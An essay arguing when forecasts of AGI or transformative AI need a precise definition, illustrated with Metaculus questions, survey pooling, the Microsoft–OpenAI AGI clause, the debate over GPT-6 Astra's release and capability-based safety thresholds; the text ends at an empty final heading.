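Most people who use a forecast of transformative AI (TAI) want to know whether the chance of TAI is high enough to justify a grant, a research project or a new law, and they never score the forecast. For that purpose, they can sometimes leave the term vague, as long as defining it precisely in different ways wouldn't change their conclusion.

### Claims that hold under every sharpening

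The philosopher Kit Fine set out the logic behind this condition in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). "Tall" has no exact cut-off, but a man of two metres is tall wherever anyone could reasonably draw the line, so it is true that he is tall. Whether a man of 1.78 metres is tall depends on the cut-off, and on Fine's account the sentence "he is tall" is then neither true nor false. Philosophers call this view supervaluationism. Each precise meaning that a vague term could reasonably have is called a sharpening, and a claim that is true under every sharpening is safe to make without choosing between them.

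Suppose a forecaster considers three more precise definitions of TAI and estimates the chance that AI will meet each one by 2036. In this invented example, the estimates are 60% for AI with an impact like electricity's, 35% for AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's, and 12% for AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% a year.

| Claim about TAI by 2036 | Electricity (60%) | Industrial revolution (35%) | 20% growth (12%) | Safe without a definition? |
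|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has at least a 10% chance | True | True | True | Yes |
| It has at least a 30% chance | True | True | False | No |
| It is more likely than not | True | False | False | No |
| It has less than a 75% chance | True | True | True | Yes |

If each sharpening is stricter than the one before, the forecaster needs to check an "at least" claim only against the strictest meaning and a "less than" claim only against the loosest. A claim that passes its check holds for all the other meanings too. But sharpenings cannot always be ordered by strictness. Vinding's imagined world, in which software slowly fixes society's values while growth falls, would be transformative by some standards but far below the growth threshold, so the forecaster would have to check it separately.

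People can still disagree about which sharpenings of the definition are reasonable. A critic might say that TAI means the automation of every occupation. If the forecaster gives that only a 4% chance, "at least 10%" doesn't hold under the critic's definition. The forecaster could reply that the industrial revolution left many occupations unautomated, so a comparable transition need not automate them all. The critic may not be convinced, but they can now focus on the one sharpening that would change the answer.

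Karnofsky's decision to make AI a funding priority does well on this test, because it required only a 10% chance of TAI by 2036. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave at least a 10% chance by 2040 even to an impact comparable to the rise of humans. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the chance of full automation of labour reached 10% in 2037, a year after Karnofsky's date, but his definition didn't require full automation. Both surveys came years after his decision, so they can't show that his estimate was sound when he made it.

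A funder should also apply the test to the decision, because a different sharpening changes the stakes as well as the probability. Karnofsky was looking for something that might match the most significant developments in history. On the invented figures, AI had a 60% chance of mattering as much as electricity, but an impact of that size would not have met his standard at any probability. The 35% and 12% chances of something larger would have met it, so his reason for funding AI holds under both of those sharpenings.

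The vagueness would cause more trouble in later decisions. A funder deciding whether to spend most of its money before 2036 may need to know whether TAI is more likely than not by then. On these figures, it is under one precise reading of the definition but not under two others, so the funder has to choose a reading first.

### One meaning for one model

Someone building a forecasting model doesn't need a shared definition of AGI if they choose one meaning and report results only for that. The AI Futures Project does this in its timelines model, which Benjamin Todd describes in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026. The model uses a series of waypoints. An Automated Coder can replace the entire software engineering staff of a project to build AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher can automate all of AI research and development. Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans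 at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Because the results are about these waypoints, a reader can learn from the model without accepting any of them as the true meaning of AGI.

The danger comes when someone applies the results to a different event. Consider this argument:

1. TAI is more likely than not by 2036.
2. TAI would make the world economy grow by 20% a year.
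3. So growth of 20% a year is more likely than not by 2036.

Given the figures above, the first statement is true only if TAI means AI with an impact like electricity's, and the second only if it means something much stronger. No single precise definition makes both true, and the forecaster's actual estimate for the conclusion is 12%. The mistake is easy to miss in a long report, where the two statements may come from different chapters.

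Stating a definition doesn't always prevent this. The forecast on Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. A reader replied that employment in those fields should then be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet in which the forecaster would either lose $1,000 or gain $3,000. A 25% chance of gaining $3,000 offsets a 75% chance of losing $1,000, so the bet would be fair if it were on AGI arriving by then. But the reader wanted to bet on employment. If the forecaster thought a collapse by then had only a 5% chance, accepting would mean an expected loss of $800. The reader may have believed that employers would replace people within months, but that is a substantive view about adoption that the forecast did not include.

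A definition can also get lost when other people repeat the claim. Earlier in 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that he thought "we've achieved AGI". According to pontifexaaman's *The Bridge to AGI*, Fridman had first defined AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang was answering a question about AGI in that sense, but the quotation spread without the definition.

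### Why vague terms work better from far away

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, disagrees with commentators who think that vagueness makes "AGI" useless. He imagines hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds and talk about how amazing it would be to stand inside a cloud. After hours of climbing, they notice a faint haze and can't tell whether they are in the cloud yet. Their uncertainty doesn't mean they were confused when they talked about it from the valley.

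Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that people should now stop relying on the term AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. In the early 2000s, people used it to contrast future systems with narrow ones that filtered spam or detected credit card fraud. No system was then close to meeting any definition of AGI, so the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was below human level in most ways but already general.

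A working definition is enough for more claims when AGI is far away, because more of them are true under every reasonable definition. In 2005, "AGI does not exist" was true under all of them, so people could say it without choosing one. By 2026 it was true under some and false under others. The same happens with forecast dates. Suppose AI meets the easiest definition in 2025 and the hardest in 2045. In 1985 those dates were 40 and 60 years away, so "several decades" was a fair answer for both. In 2026 the first date has passed and the second is 19 years away.

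*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, an earlier LessWrong post, drew the bolder conclusion that widespread argument about whether AGI exists suggests it is close. It compared this to planning a trip to New York. People who are far away readily agree to buy plane tickets, but as the trip gets closer they argue about whether they meant the state or the city, and then about which theatre and which seats. A reader objected that, by the same reasoning, disagreement about what the second coming will look like would show that it is upon us. The objection is a good one, because people argue about terms both when they are close to the thing and when nobody has clearly defined it. AI systems' capabilities are much better evidence of how close AGI is than the amount of argument about the word.

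Closeness also wouldn't cause much trouble if systems met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner points out that this once seemed possible. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student and then a PhD graduate, the differences between definitions might not have mattered much in practice. Instead, its abilities have been "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and far below at others.

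Todd gives an example from a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 others, which compares AI with people on ten cognitive abilities. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, where 100% is the human level. It was near that level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in speed, memory, and visual and auditory processing. AI had therefore almost met a definition based on academic knowledge in 2025, but years could pass between meeting that definition and meeting one that requires all ten abilities.

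Researchers also disagree about whether AGI has to reach human level. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article for Scientific American, George Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers generality separate from level of ability. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas therefore thinks that AGI has existed since AI acquired language, a view he published in 2023. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field, thinks that today's systems still don't qualify. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn better from far less reading.

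### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him as also calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

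In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that this had not happened. He thought that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) would "cross most people's AGI threshold". A pollster could test this claim, because it is about how many people's definitions AI meets. In the Cybernews poll, fewer than a quarter of AI researchers thought that AGI already existed. That does not support "most", though the poll gave respondents a definition instead of asking for their own.

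On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips and invested $30 billion in the company that year. Nvidia's financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but Huang gave no definition to check it against. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026) counts this as his second declaration that year. In the first, he had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Because he gave different grounds each time, the second declaration doesn't confirm the first.

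Sources disagree about whether Brockman was using a definition. The Next Web says he used OpenAI's, which is "systems generally smarter than humans". The AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, concluded in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither he nor Huang had specified one. OpenAI has also defined AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a reader who wanted to hold Brockman to his company's definition would have had to choose between the two.

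The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests proposed by researchers, while stressing that the field has no generally accepted test. The tests range from Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine must converse like a person, to ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Nobody had directly tested Astra on all of them, and for some the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

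The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is correct, it would be better evidence of the state of OpenAI's research than of whether Astra is AGI.

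Astra's most striking result came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, which depend on the software connecting the model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and in that setup it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

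So even an exact test needed a decision about conditions before anyone could say how well Astra had done. ARC Prize chose to publish both scores with clear labels. It considers the standard conditions fairer for comparing companies' models and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is much more open-ended. ARC Prize had said at the test's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it is hard to argue that it raised the bar after the fact.

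That accusation is more convincing against some other critics. Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester replied in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Marcus had helped develop one definition of AGI but then based his argument on the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. If Forrester is right, Marcus had made it harder to tell what would change his mind, but he was still right that Huang had given readers nothing to assess.

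"Astra is AGI" therefore fails the test, because it is true on Agüera y Arcas's definition, false on Bach's and unproven on ARC Prize's. "Astra is not AGI" fails for the same reason. Brockman could have avoided much of the argument by naming a kind of work and claiming that Astra did it better than people. Critics could then have challenged the evidence.

Todd had argued months earlier that people should not say AGI is here. The most prominent definitions require AI to match skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and he thought there were good reasons to draw the line there. AI with narrower abilities makes human workers more productive, as other tools do, while AI that can do almost everything a person can do is more like a huge number of additional workers, and might cause explosive growth or leave humans with little control. Todd wanted to reserve the term for the kind of AI he was warning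 about, because if people apply it to today's systems, they may see that life is much the same and conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

Some of the evidence in Todd's essay is now out of date. He wrote that AI often failed at simple web navigation, for example, but OpenAI presents the use of ordinary software as one of Astra's main strengths. Todd's point about the warning doesn't depend on that example, though it does depend on a guess about how audiences react. Siegler guessed differently, that headlines about the "AGI era" would make people expect the world to change overnight and then feed a backlash when it didn't. Neither offers evidence about what readers concluded. They might both be right about different readers, and both would rather OpenAI had not said it.

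### Does "transformative AI" avoid the problem?

Brockman and Huang claimed that AGI had arrived. It would have been much harder to claim that TAI had, on definitions that require effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, since the world economy was growing at nothing like 20% a year. A term based on effects is still useful while those effects are distant, even after a term based on abilities has become contentious. Todd likes that TAI focuses on what matters most about AI, but he points out that it doesn't identify which systems will be transformative and has never caught on with the public.

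However, some more precise definitions of TAI are already close enough to being met to cause disputes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested larger language models as a possible example of their middle level, so someone who adopts that level could argue that TAI is already here. Cotra's threshold is far higher, but it concerns potential growth, so two economists could disagree about whether a new model meets it long before growth figures change.

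The effects of AI may also be as uneven as its abilities. Drug discovery might speed up tenfold while most offices change little, or one country might boom while its neighbours stagnate. The definitions based on science, jobs and world output would then give different results, as the definitions of AGI do now. The industrial revolution is a discouraging precedent because its eventual effects may have been all but guaranteed decades before world growth accelerated. People living through those decades could have argued in good faith about whether a transformation was under way.

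TAI will therefore probably have the same problem later. Whether a forecaster needs a definition depends on how close the forecast date is to the first disputed cases. "TAI will arrive this century" can be safe without one, but "TAI will arrive by 2030" probably isn't, because a system that meets the loosest definition by then may not meet any of the others.

### Is there a milestone to define?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better definitions would help. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb had immediate effects on the world. With AGI, they expect that no level of ability will stand out as decisive and that the economic effects will take decades to spread, as those of electricity and computing did. They argue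 that businesses and governments will have no reason to do anything differently if a company declares that it has built AGI.

They think the many competing definitions are a symptom of this. People care about AGI because of its expected effects but have to define it by the properties of a system, and the two are only loosely connected. Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each of the usual approaches:

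- Definitions based on impact describe the state of the world more than the machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people, and no laboratory test can settle that.
- Definitions based on inner workings, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect, are hard to apply because researchers cannot easily observe those workings.
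- Definitions based on test scores encourage companies to build systems that do well on the tests without necessarily being useful.

On the day a company releases an AI system, nobody knows whether it will transform the world, because that depends on what people do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we can meaningfully judge whether a system was AGI only in hindsight. The same would be true of TAI under any definition that requires the effects to have happened.

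People can forecast an event even if it is gradual or not immediately visible. Demographers forecast the year in which the world's population will peak, even though nobody will notice on the day and statisticians will confirm it only later. A gradual change has a date once someone specifies how much change counts. That threshold may be somewhat arbitrary, but two forecasters who use the same one can still compare their predictions.

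Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect the economic effects to take decades. Someone who expects those effects within two years disagrees with their forecast, and the two sides could find out who was right only by specifying which effects they meant and how large. So the objection gives forecasters a reason to stop treating AGI as a single decisive moment, but they still need working definitions.

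The events of September 2026 support their prediction about declarations. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported little market reaction to the announcement. In 2025, Jasmine Sun had similarly predicted in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* that a company would declare AGI, people would argue online about whether it counted, and the outside world would look much as it had the day before. But a muted reaction over a few days can't show that the effects of AI will be slow. Investors may have already expected a model like Astra, or may not have believed Huang.

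Another threshold, for cyber capability, mattered a great deal at the same launch. OpenAI's safety rules call this capability "critical" when a model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after finding that the model could reach this level, and limited its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a narrow threshold for one kind of risk, and that they were objecting to AGI. Still, it shows that reaching a level of ability can be a reason to act immediately, before the technology has spread, if someone has already written down what counts as reaching it and what should follow.

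They also concede that AI might become able to improve itself in a way that greatly speeds up AI research, which could cause some sudden effects even if most of the economy changed slowly. They doubt this will happen, because data collection, computing costs and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would all hold it back. But they want early warning systems in case they are wrong, and they point out that AGI could exist without self-improvement, or self-improvement without AGI. OpenAI says Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. Siegler thinks that if such work accelerates, it will matter far more than any declaration of AGI. An early warning system would have to track this kind of work directly, and it would be of little use unless all the companies reporting to it counted the same things.

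## When do the parties need one agreed definition?

Some people in AI safety think that forecasters must agree on common, testable definitions before they discuss timelines, because the discussion is meaningless otherwise. They give a good example, in which one person says that AGI already exists and another says that it never will, because even a machine that could do everything a human can would not be "truly" intelligent. Both might expect the same technology and the same effects over the next few years, yet they give opposite answers about when AGI will arrive. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* similarly argues that measurement has to start with agreement on the general concept.

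The example shows that these two people's dates for AGI are uninformative. But they can drop the word, as Chalmers suggests, and still debate the future without agreeing on what it means.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, agree with much of this account of the problem but propose a different solution. They describe an "Illusion of Consensus", in which researchers who use the same term appear to share goals that they dispute. They also argue that vague goals make research claims hard to refute, because people can interpret a result after the fact as progress towards many different things. Their solution is for researchers to name specific goals and accept that different groups will pursue different ones. They decline to define AGI and don't ask the field to agree on a definition. They see disagreement about AGI as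 a sign of conflicting values and want researchers to discuss it openly.

That advice suits people choosing what to work on, since a company automating office work and a scientist studying the mind don't need the same target. It doesn't help two people who have bet on the same event. Restating a forecast is enough when people only want to understand each other, but they need one agreed definition when they have to declare a winner, combine several forecasts into one, end a contract or decide whether a safety rule applies.

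### Scoring forecasts and settling bets

A forecasting question describes an event, the evidence that will show whether it has happened, and who decides if the evidence is unclear. Someone later applies these rules to "resolve" the question, and the website scores every forecaster against the same answer.

When forecasts are scored, the definition can determine who wins. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gives it 10%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI is judged to have arrived by then, the first forecaster scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If not, they swap scores. The first forecaster could therefore score 0.01 under a loose definition and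 0.81 under a strict one, without any difference in what AI can do.

Everyone whose forecasts are scored together needs the same definition. They accept it by taking part, even if they think it is a poor definition of AGI.

The best-known example is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a Metaculus question that a user called Anthony opened in January 2020. About 1,700 people had answered it by October 2025. An early Metaculus text, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to meet four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet.

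| Criterion | Could a system still meet it as written? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", an award for conversation programs | Yes, if someone stages a comparable test. The contest itself doesn't have to be running, but people may dispute what is comparable. |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to | Yes. The rule sets no limit on training data, so a model may have seen the questions before. |
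| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Only if its developer can show how many exams were in the data. |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Yes, though a model that has read guides to the game may not count as having learned it by playing. |

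The SAT criterion has aged worst. It limits the number of SAT exams in the training data so that a system can't pass by memorising old ones. But today's leading models learn from so much text that it very likely includes more than ten SAT exams, so a model could be far better at mathematics than the criterion requires and still fail it. At least one later quotation of the criteria omits the limit. Without it, the criterion is again easy to meet, but anyone who forecast under the early text was answering a slightly harder question.

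In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four criteria as reportedly met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires one "unified" system to meet all the criteria, and his count combines three separate models. A newer model could probably do everything those three did, but someone would have to demonstrate this or its developers would have to claim it credibly.

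Metaculus uses "unified" to mean that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, but it might not exclude one large model that a company had trained specially on these four tasks, and few people would call that AGI. The criteria could also exclude a system that does most office work well, because nobody had tested it on the game.

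Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting websites have to narrow a broad idea such as AGI to something they can verify. They think this probably makes the websites' forecast dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, because narrower targets are easier to reach. That is generally plausible, but a single narrow criterion can also keep a question unresolved, as the Atari game shows.

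### Fixed criteria or a panel

A panel of judges can rule on cases that the criteria's writers didn't foresee. If people dispute whether a system meets the weak-AGI criteria, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. A vote by such a committee is also one of three ways to resolve Metaculus's harder question about the first general AI system, according to the rules as copied on the prediction market Manifold. That vote doesn't have to wait for a demonstration or a claim by the developers.

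A panel could reject a system that met the wording by a trick. But forecasters would then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the progress of AI, and the panel may have in mind a meaning that the forecasters never considered. Naming particular people to the panel is also impractical if they may die before the question resolves. The weak-AGI question can stay open until 1 January 2200, when its author will no longer be alive to vote.

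Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* combined the two approaches by letting people bet play money on the Metaculus question. The market would pay out on "yes" if AI had met the Metaculus definition by the deadline and industry experts agreed that it had. At one point traders put the chance at 29%. One of them bet 500 units of play money on "no", citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Six weeks after the deadline, Mollick still listed the game as an unmet requirement.

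Another user wanted to bet but refused these terms, saying that industry experts are biased, and asked for a definition instead. The complaint was reasonable, since people who work for AI companies may profit from an announcement that AGI has arrived. The terms also didn't say which experts would decide, how many had to agree, or what would happen if a system met every criterion and the experts still said no. This user and the market's creator could have bet without agreeing on what AGI is, as long as they agreed on what would count as winning.

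A smaller market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, depends on the judgement of its creator, who will decide whether they feel comfortable calling a system AGI once it has satisfied the Metaculus question. The few people who traded put a 76% chance on the Metaculus question being too weak, but they bet so little play money that the figure is almost meaningless. The rule is still usable, because traders know in advance whose opinion will count, and anyone who distrusts that person can stay out.

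### Combining forecasts

In a survey, mixed definitions can cause trouble even before anyone has to judge whether TAI has arrived. Suppose five people each give the year by which they think TAI is as likely as not to have arrived. Two of them use meaning A, under which AI can do most paid work, and say 2030 and 2032. The other three use meaning B, under which AI has made the world economy grow ten times faster, and say 2045, 2050 and 2060.

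The median of the five dates is 2045. But the median is 2031 among those who used A and 2050 among those who used B, so 2045 is not a good summary of the forecasts under either definition. The mean, 2043, has the same problem.

The pooled date can also move when nobody's expectations have changed. The table adds the answer each of these forecasters would have given for the other meaning.

| Forecaster | Date given for "TAI" | Date for A | Date for B |
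|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 (A) | 2030 | 2044 |
| 2 | 2032 (A) | 2032 | 2048 |
| 3 | 2045 (B) | 2034 | 2045 |
| 4 | 2050 (B) | 2036 | 2050 |
| 5 | 2060 (B) | 2035 | 2060 |
| **Median** | **2045** | **2034** | **2048** |

If the fifth forecaster reads an article that uses "TAI" in sense A and adopts that sense, their answer changes from 2060 to 2035. The five dates are now 2030, 2032, 2035, 2045 and 2050, so the median falls from 2045 to 2035. A newspaper could then report that experts had brought their forecasts forward by ten years, even though none of them had changed their mind about what will happen or when.

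Sorting the dates by meaning only partly solves the problem, because forecasters still choose which group they are in. When the fifth forecaster switches, the median for A moves from 2031 to 2032 and the median for B from 2050 to halfway between 2047 and 2048. The reliable solution is to ask all five forecasters for a date under each meaning. The medians are then 2034 for A and 2048 for B, and they don't change if a forecaster changes which meaning they call TAI.

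A survey organiser can set the definitions alone. Respondents don't have to like them or agree on which one should be called transformative AI, but they have to answer the question as written. Someone who collects published forecasts can't ask the forecasters what they meant, so the best they can do is report the forecasts for each meaning separately and leave out any whose meaning is unclear.

Surveys that track opinion over time need to keep the same wording between rounds. A poll that asked about "AGI" every year without defining it would be hard to interpret after September 2026, when well-known executives said AGI had arrived. Some respondents might have adopted a looser meaning and so given earlier dates, while others might have raised their standard because existing systems had come close to the old one. AI Impacts avoided much of this problem by keeping its questions nearly identical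 across four surveys.

Consistency requires organisers to keep the original wording, even if they might now regret it. To change it, they can spend one round giving the old wording to a random half of the respondents and the new wording to the other half. The difference between the halves shows how much the revision changes the answers, and organisers can adjust for it when they compare later results with earlier ones.

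### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, AGI was a term in a business agreement worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

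This gave the companies opposite interests in how AGI was defined. A lower bar would free OpenAI sooner and leave Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, with less protection. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. The charter's definition offered Microsoft little protection, because OpenAI could have argued about which work was economically valuable and how much of it counted as "most".

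The companies had apparently agreed on a more exact definition in 2023. Willison recounts that the news site The Information reported in December 2024 on their undisclosed agreement, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That maximum was about $100 billion.

This is an odd definition of intelligence, because a narrow product could earn $100 billion if enough people paid for it, and a system that could do any job might earn much less if competitors drove down its price. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to economic value as the main goal of AI research because it leaves out so much that matters to science and society. In a contract with investors, though, profit was close to what the parties cared about, since Microsoft had an interest in keeping its rights until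 its investment could pay off. The weak point was the word "able", because, as with Cotra's growth threshold, someone would have had to estimate what the systems could earn before they had earned it.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement in a joint statement. OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The statement did not name the panel's members or specify a test for them to apply. However, the agreement also made less depend on their verdict. Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 even without a verdict.

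The new arrangement lasted six months. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that set fixed dates for much of what had previously depended on AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
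| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products on any cloud service |
| Payments from OpenAI to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

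The April announcement never uses the term "AGI". Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. This is hard to dispute for the payments, but it is only an inference for the rights to research methods, because the companies published a summary rather than the contract.

The change mattered within months, when Brockman claimed in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI. He was only giving a personal opinion, but under the October terms, a formal declaration to the same effect could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft if the panel had agreed. Lawyers on both sides would therefore have had reason to study his wording. Under the April terms, the payments continue whether or not he was right.

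The companies therefore needed one definition for as long as money depended on AGI, and they tried at least two ways of supplying it. In the end they found it easier to stop tying money to AGI. Anyone negotiating over a disputed term can do the same if a date or a sum of money would serve the same purpose. But 2030 would have been a poor substitute if Microsoft had wanted to give up its rights only when AI became powerful enough to be dangerous.

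### Deciding when governments and companies must act

RAND's exercises on AGI show what can happen when officials face a crisis without a shared definition of the term. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the US president, and someone playing the National Security Advisor guided their discussion. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it said represented AGI, and wanted the government's support.

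Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Participants also disagreed about the stakes. Some worried most about falling behind China and wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Others worried most about AI safety and were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

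Predd and colleagues describe the definition's influence more mildly than Sarma and colleagues do, and their own summary doesn't say how many people changed their advice or by how much. The exercise also didn't isolate the definition's effect, since participants chose their own meanings and differed in what they feared. Rich Girven's RAND piece on the whole series counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run, so the six runs of Two Moonshots probably involved around 80 people. This evidence is enough to show that the confusion occurs among experienced people, but not how much harm it does.

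A shared definition would have solved only part of the problem. Even if everyone had accepted the company's threshold as AGI, they would still have needed to know whether the company had crossed it, what the system could do and how long a rival would take to catch up. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Learning that the system could disable a power grid would help an official decide what to do more than confirming that it was AGI.

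Policymakers can also agree that AI poses risks without agreeing on the term "AGI". The Federation of American Scientists (2026) held a meeting in January 2026 with experts and members of Congress, including Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. Participants broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could pose serious risks to the economy and national security, even though they regarded "AGI" as contested and the timing as uncertain. They thought the risks would grow as AI gained particular abilities rather than appear at a single milestone.

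AI companies' safety frameworks follow the same reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have rules that call for stronger precautions when a model gains specific dangerous capabilities. Sarma and colleagues explain that a model could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion well before it was AGI by anyone's definition. If a rule required extra safeguards only once AI could match professionals in 90% of occupations, it wouldn't cover a model that could break into well-protected computer systems but couldn't do most jobs. Conversely, a system might do most economically valuable work without being able to pursue its own goals, an ability that worries many safety researchers.

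A capability threshold still needs a definition, and the parties may still want different answers. A company that writes its own threshold and tests its own model is in much the same position as OpenAI was when it alone could declare AGI. It may be reluctant to conclude that a profitable model is too dangerous to release. An outside evaluator can reduce this conflict of interest, but only if the company and the evaluator have agreed beforehand on the test, the conditions and the required response. If a government wants one rule for the whole industry, every company has to use the same threshold, even if its own framework sets a different one.

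Some policymakers prefer to set thresholds by the computing power used to train a model, which may be easier to observe than what the model can do. The October 2025 agreement similarly required Microsoft's models to stay within limits on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. Such thresholds make agreement easier, but they measure something less relevant than a model's abilities. Sarma and colleagues consider them crude. Two models trained with equal computing power can have very different abilities, companies can design models to stay just under the limit, and outsiders often can't check the figures.

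### Who has to agree

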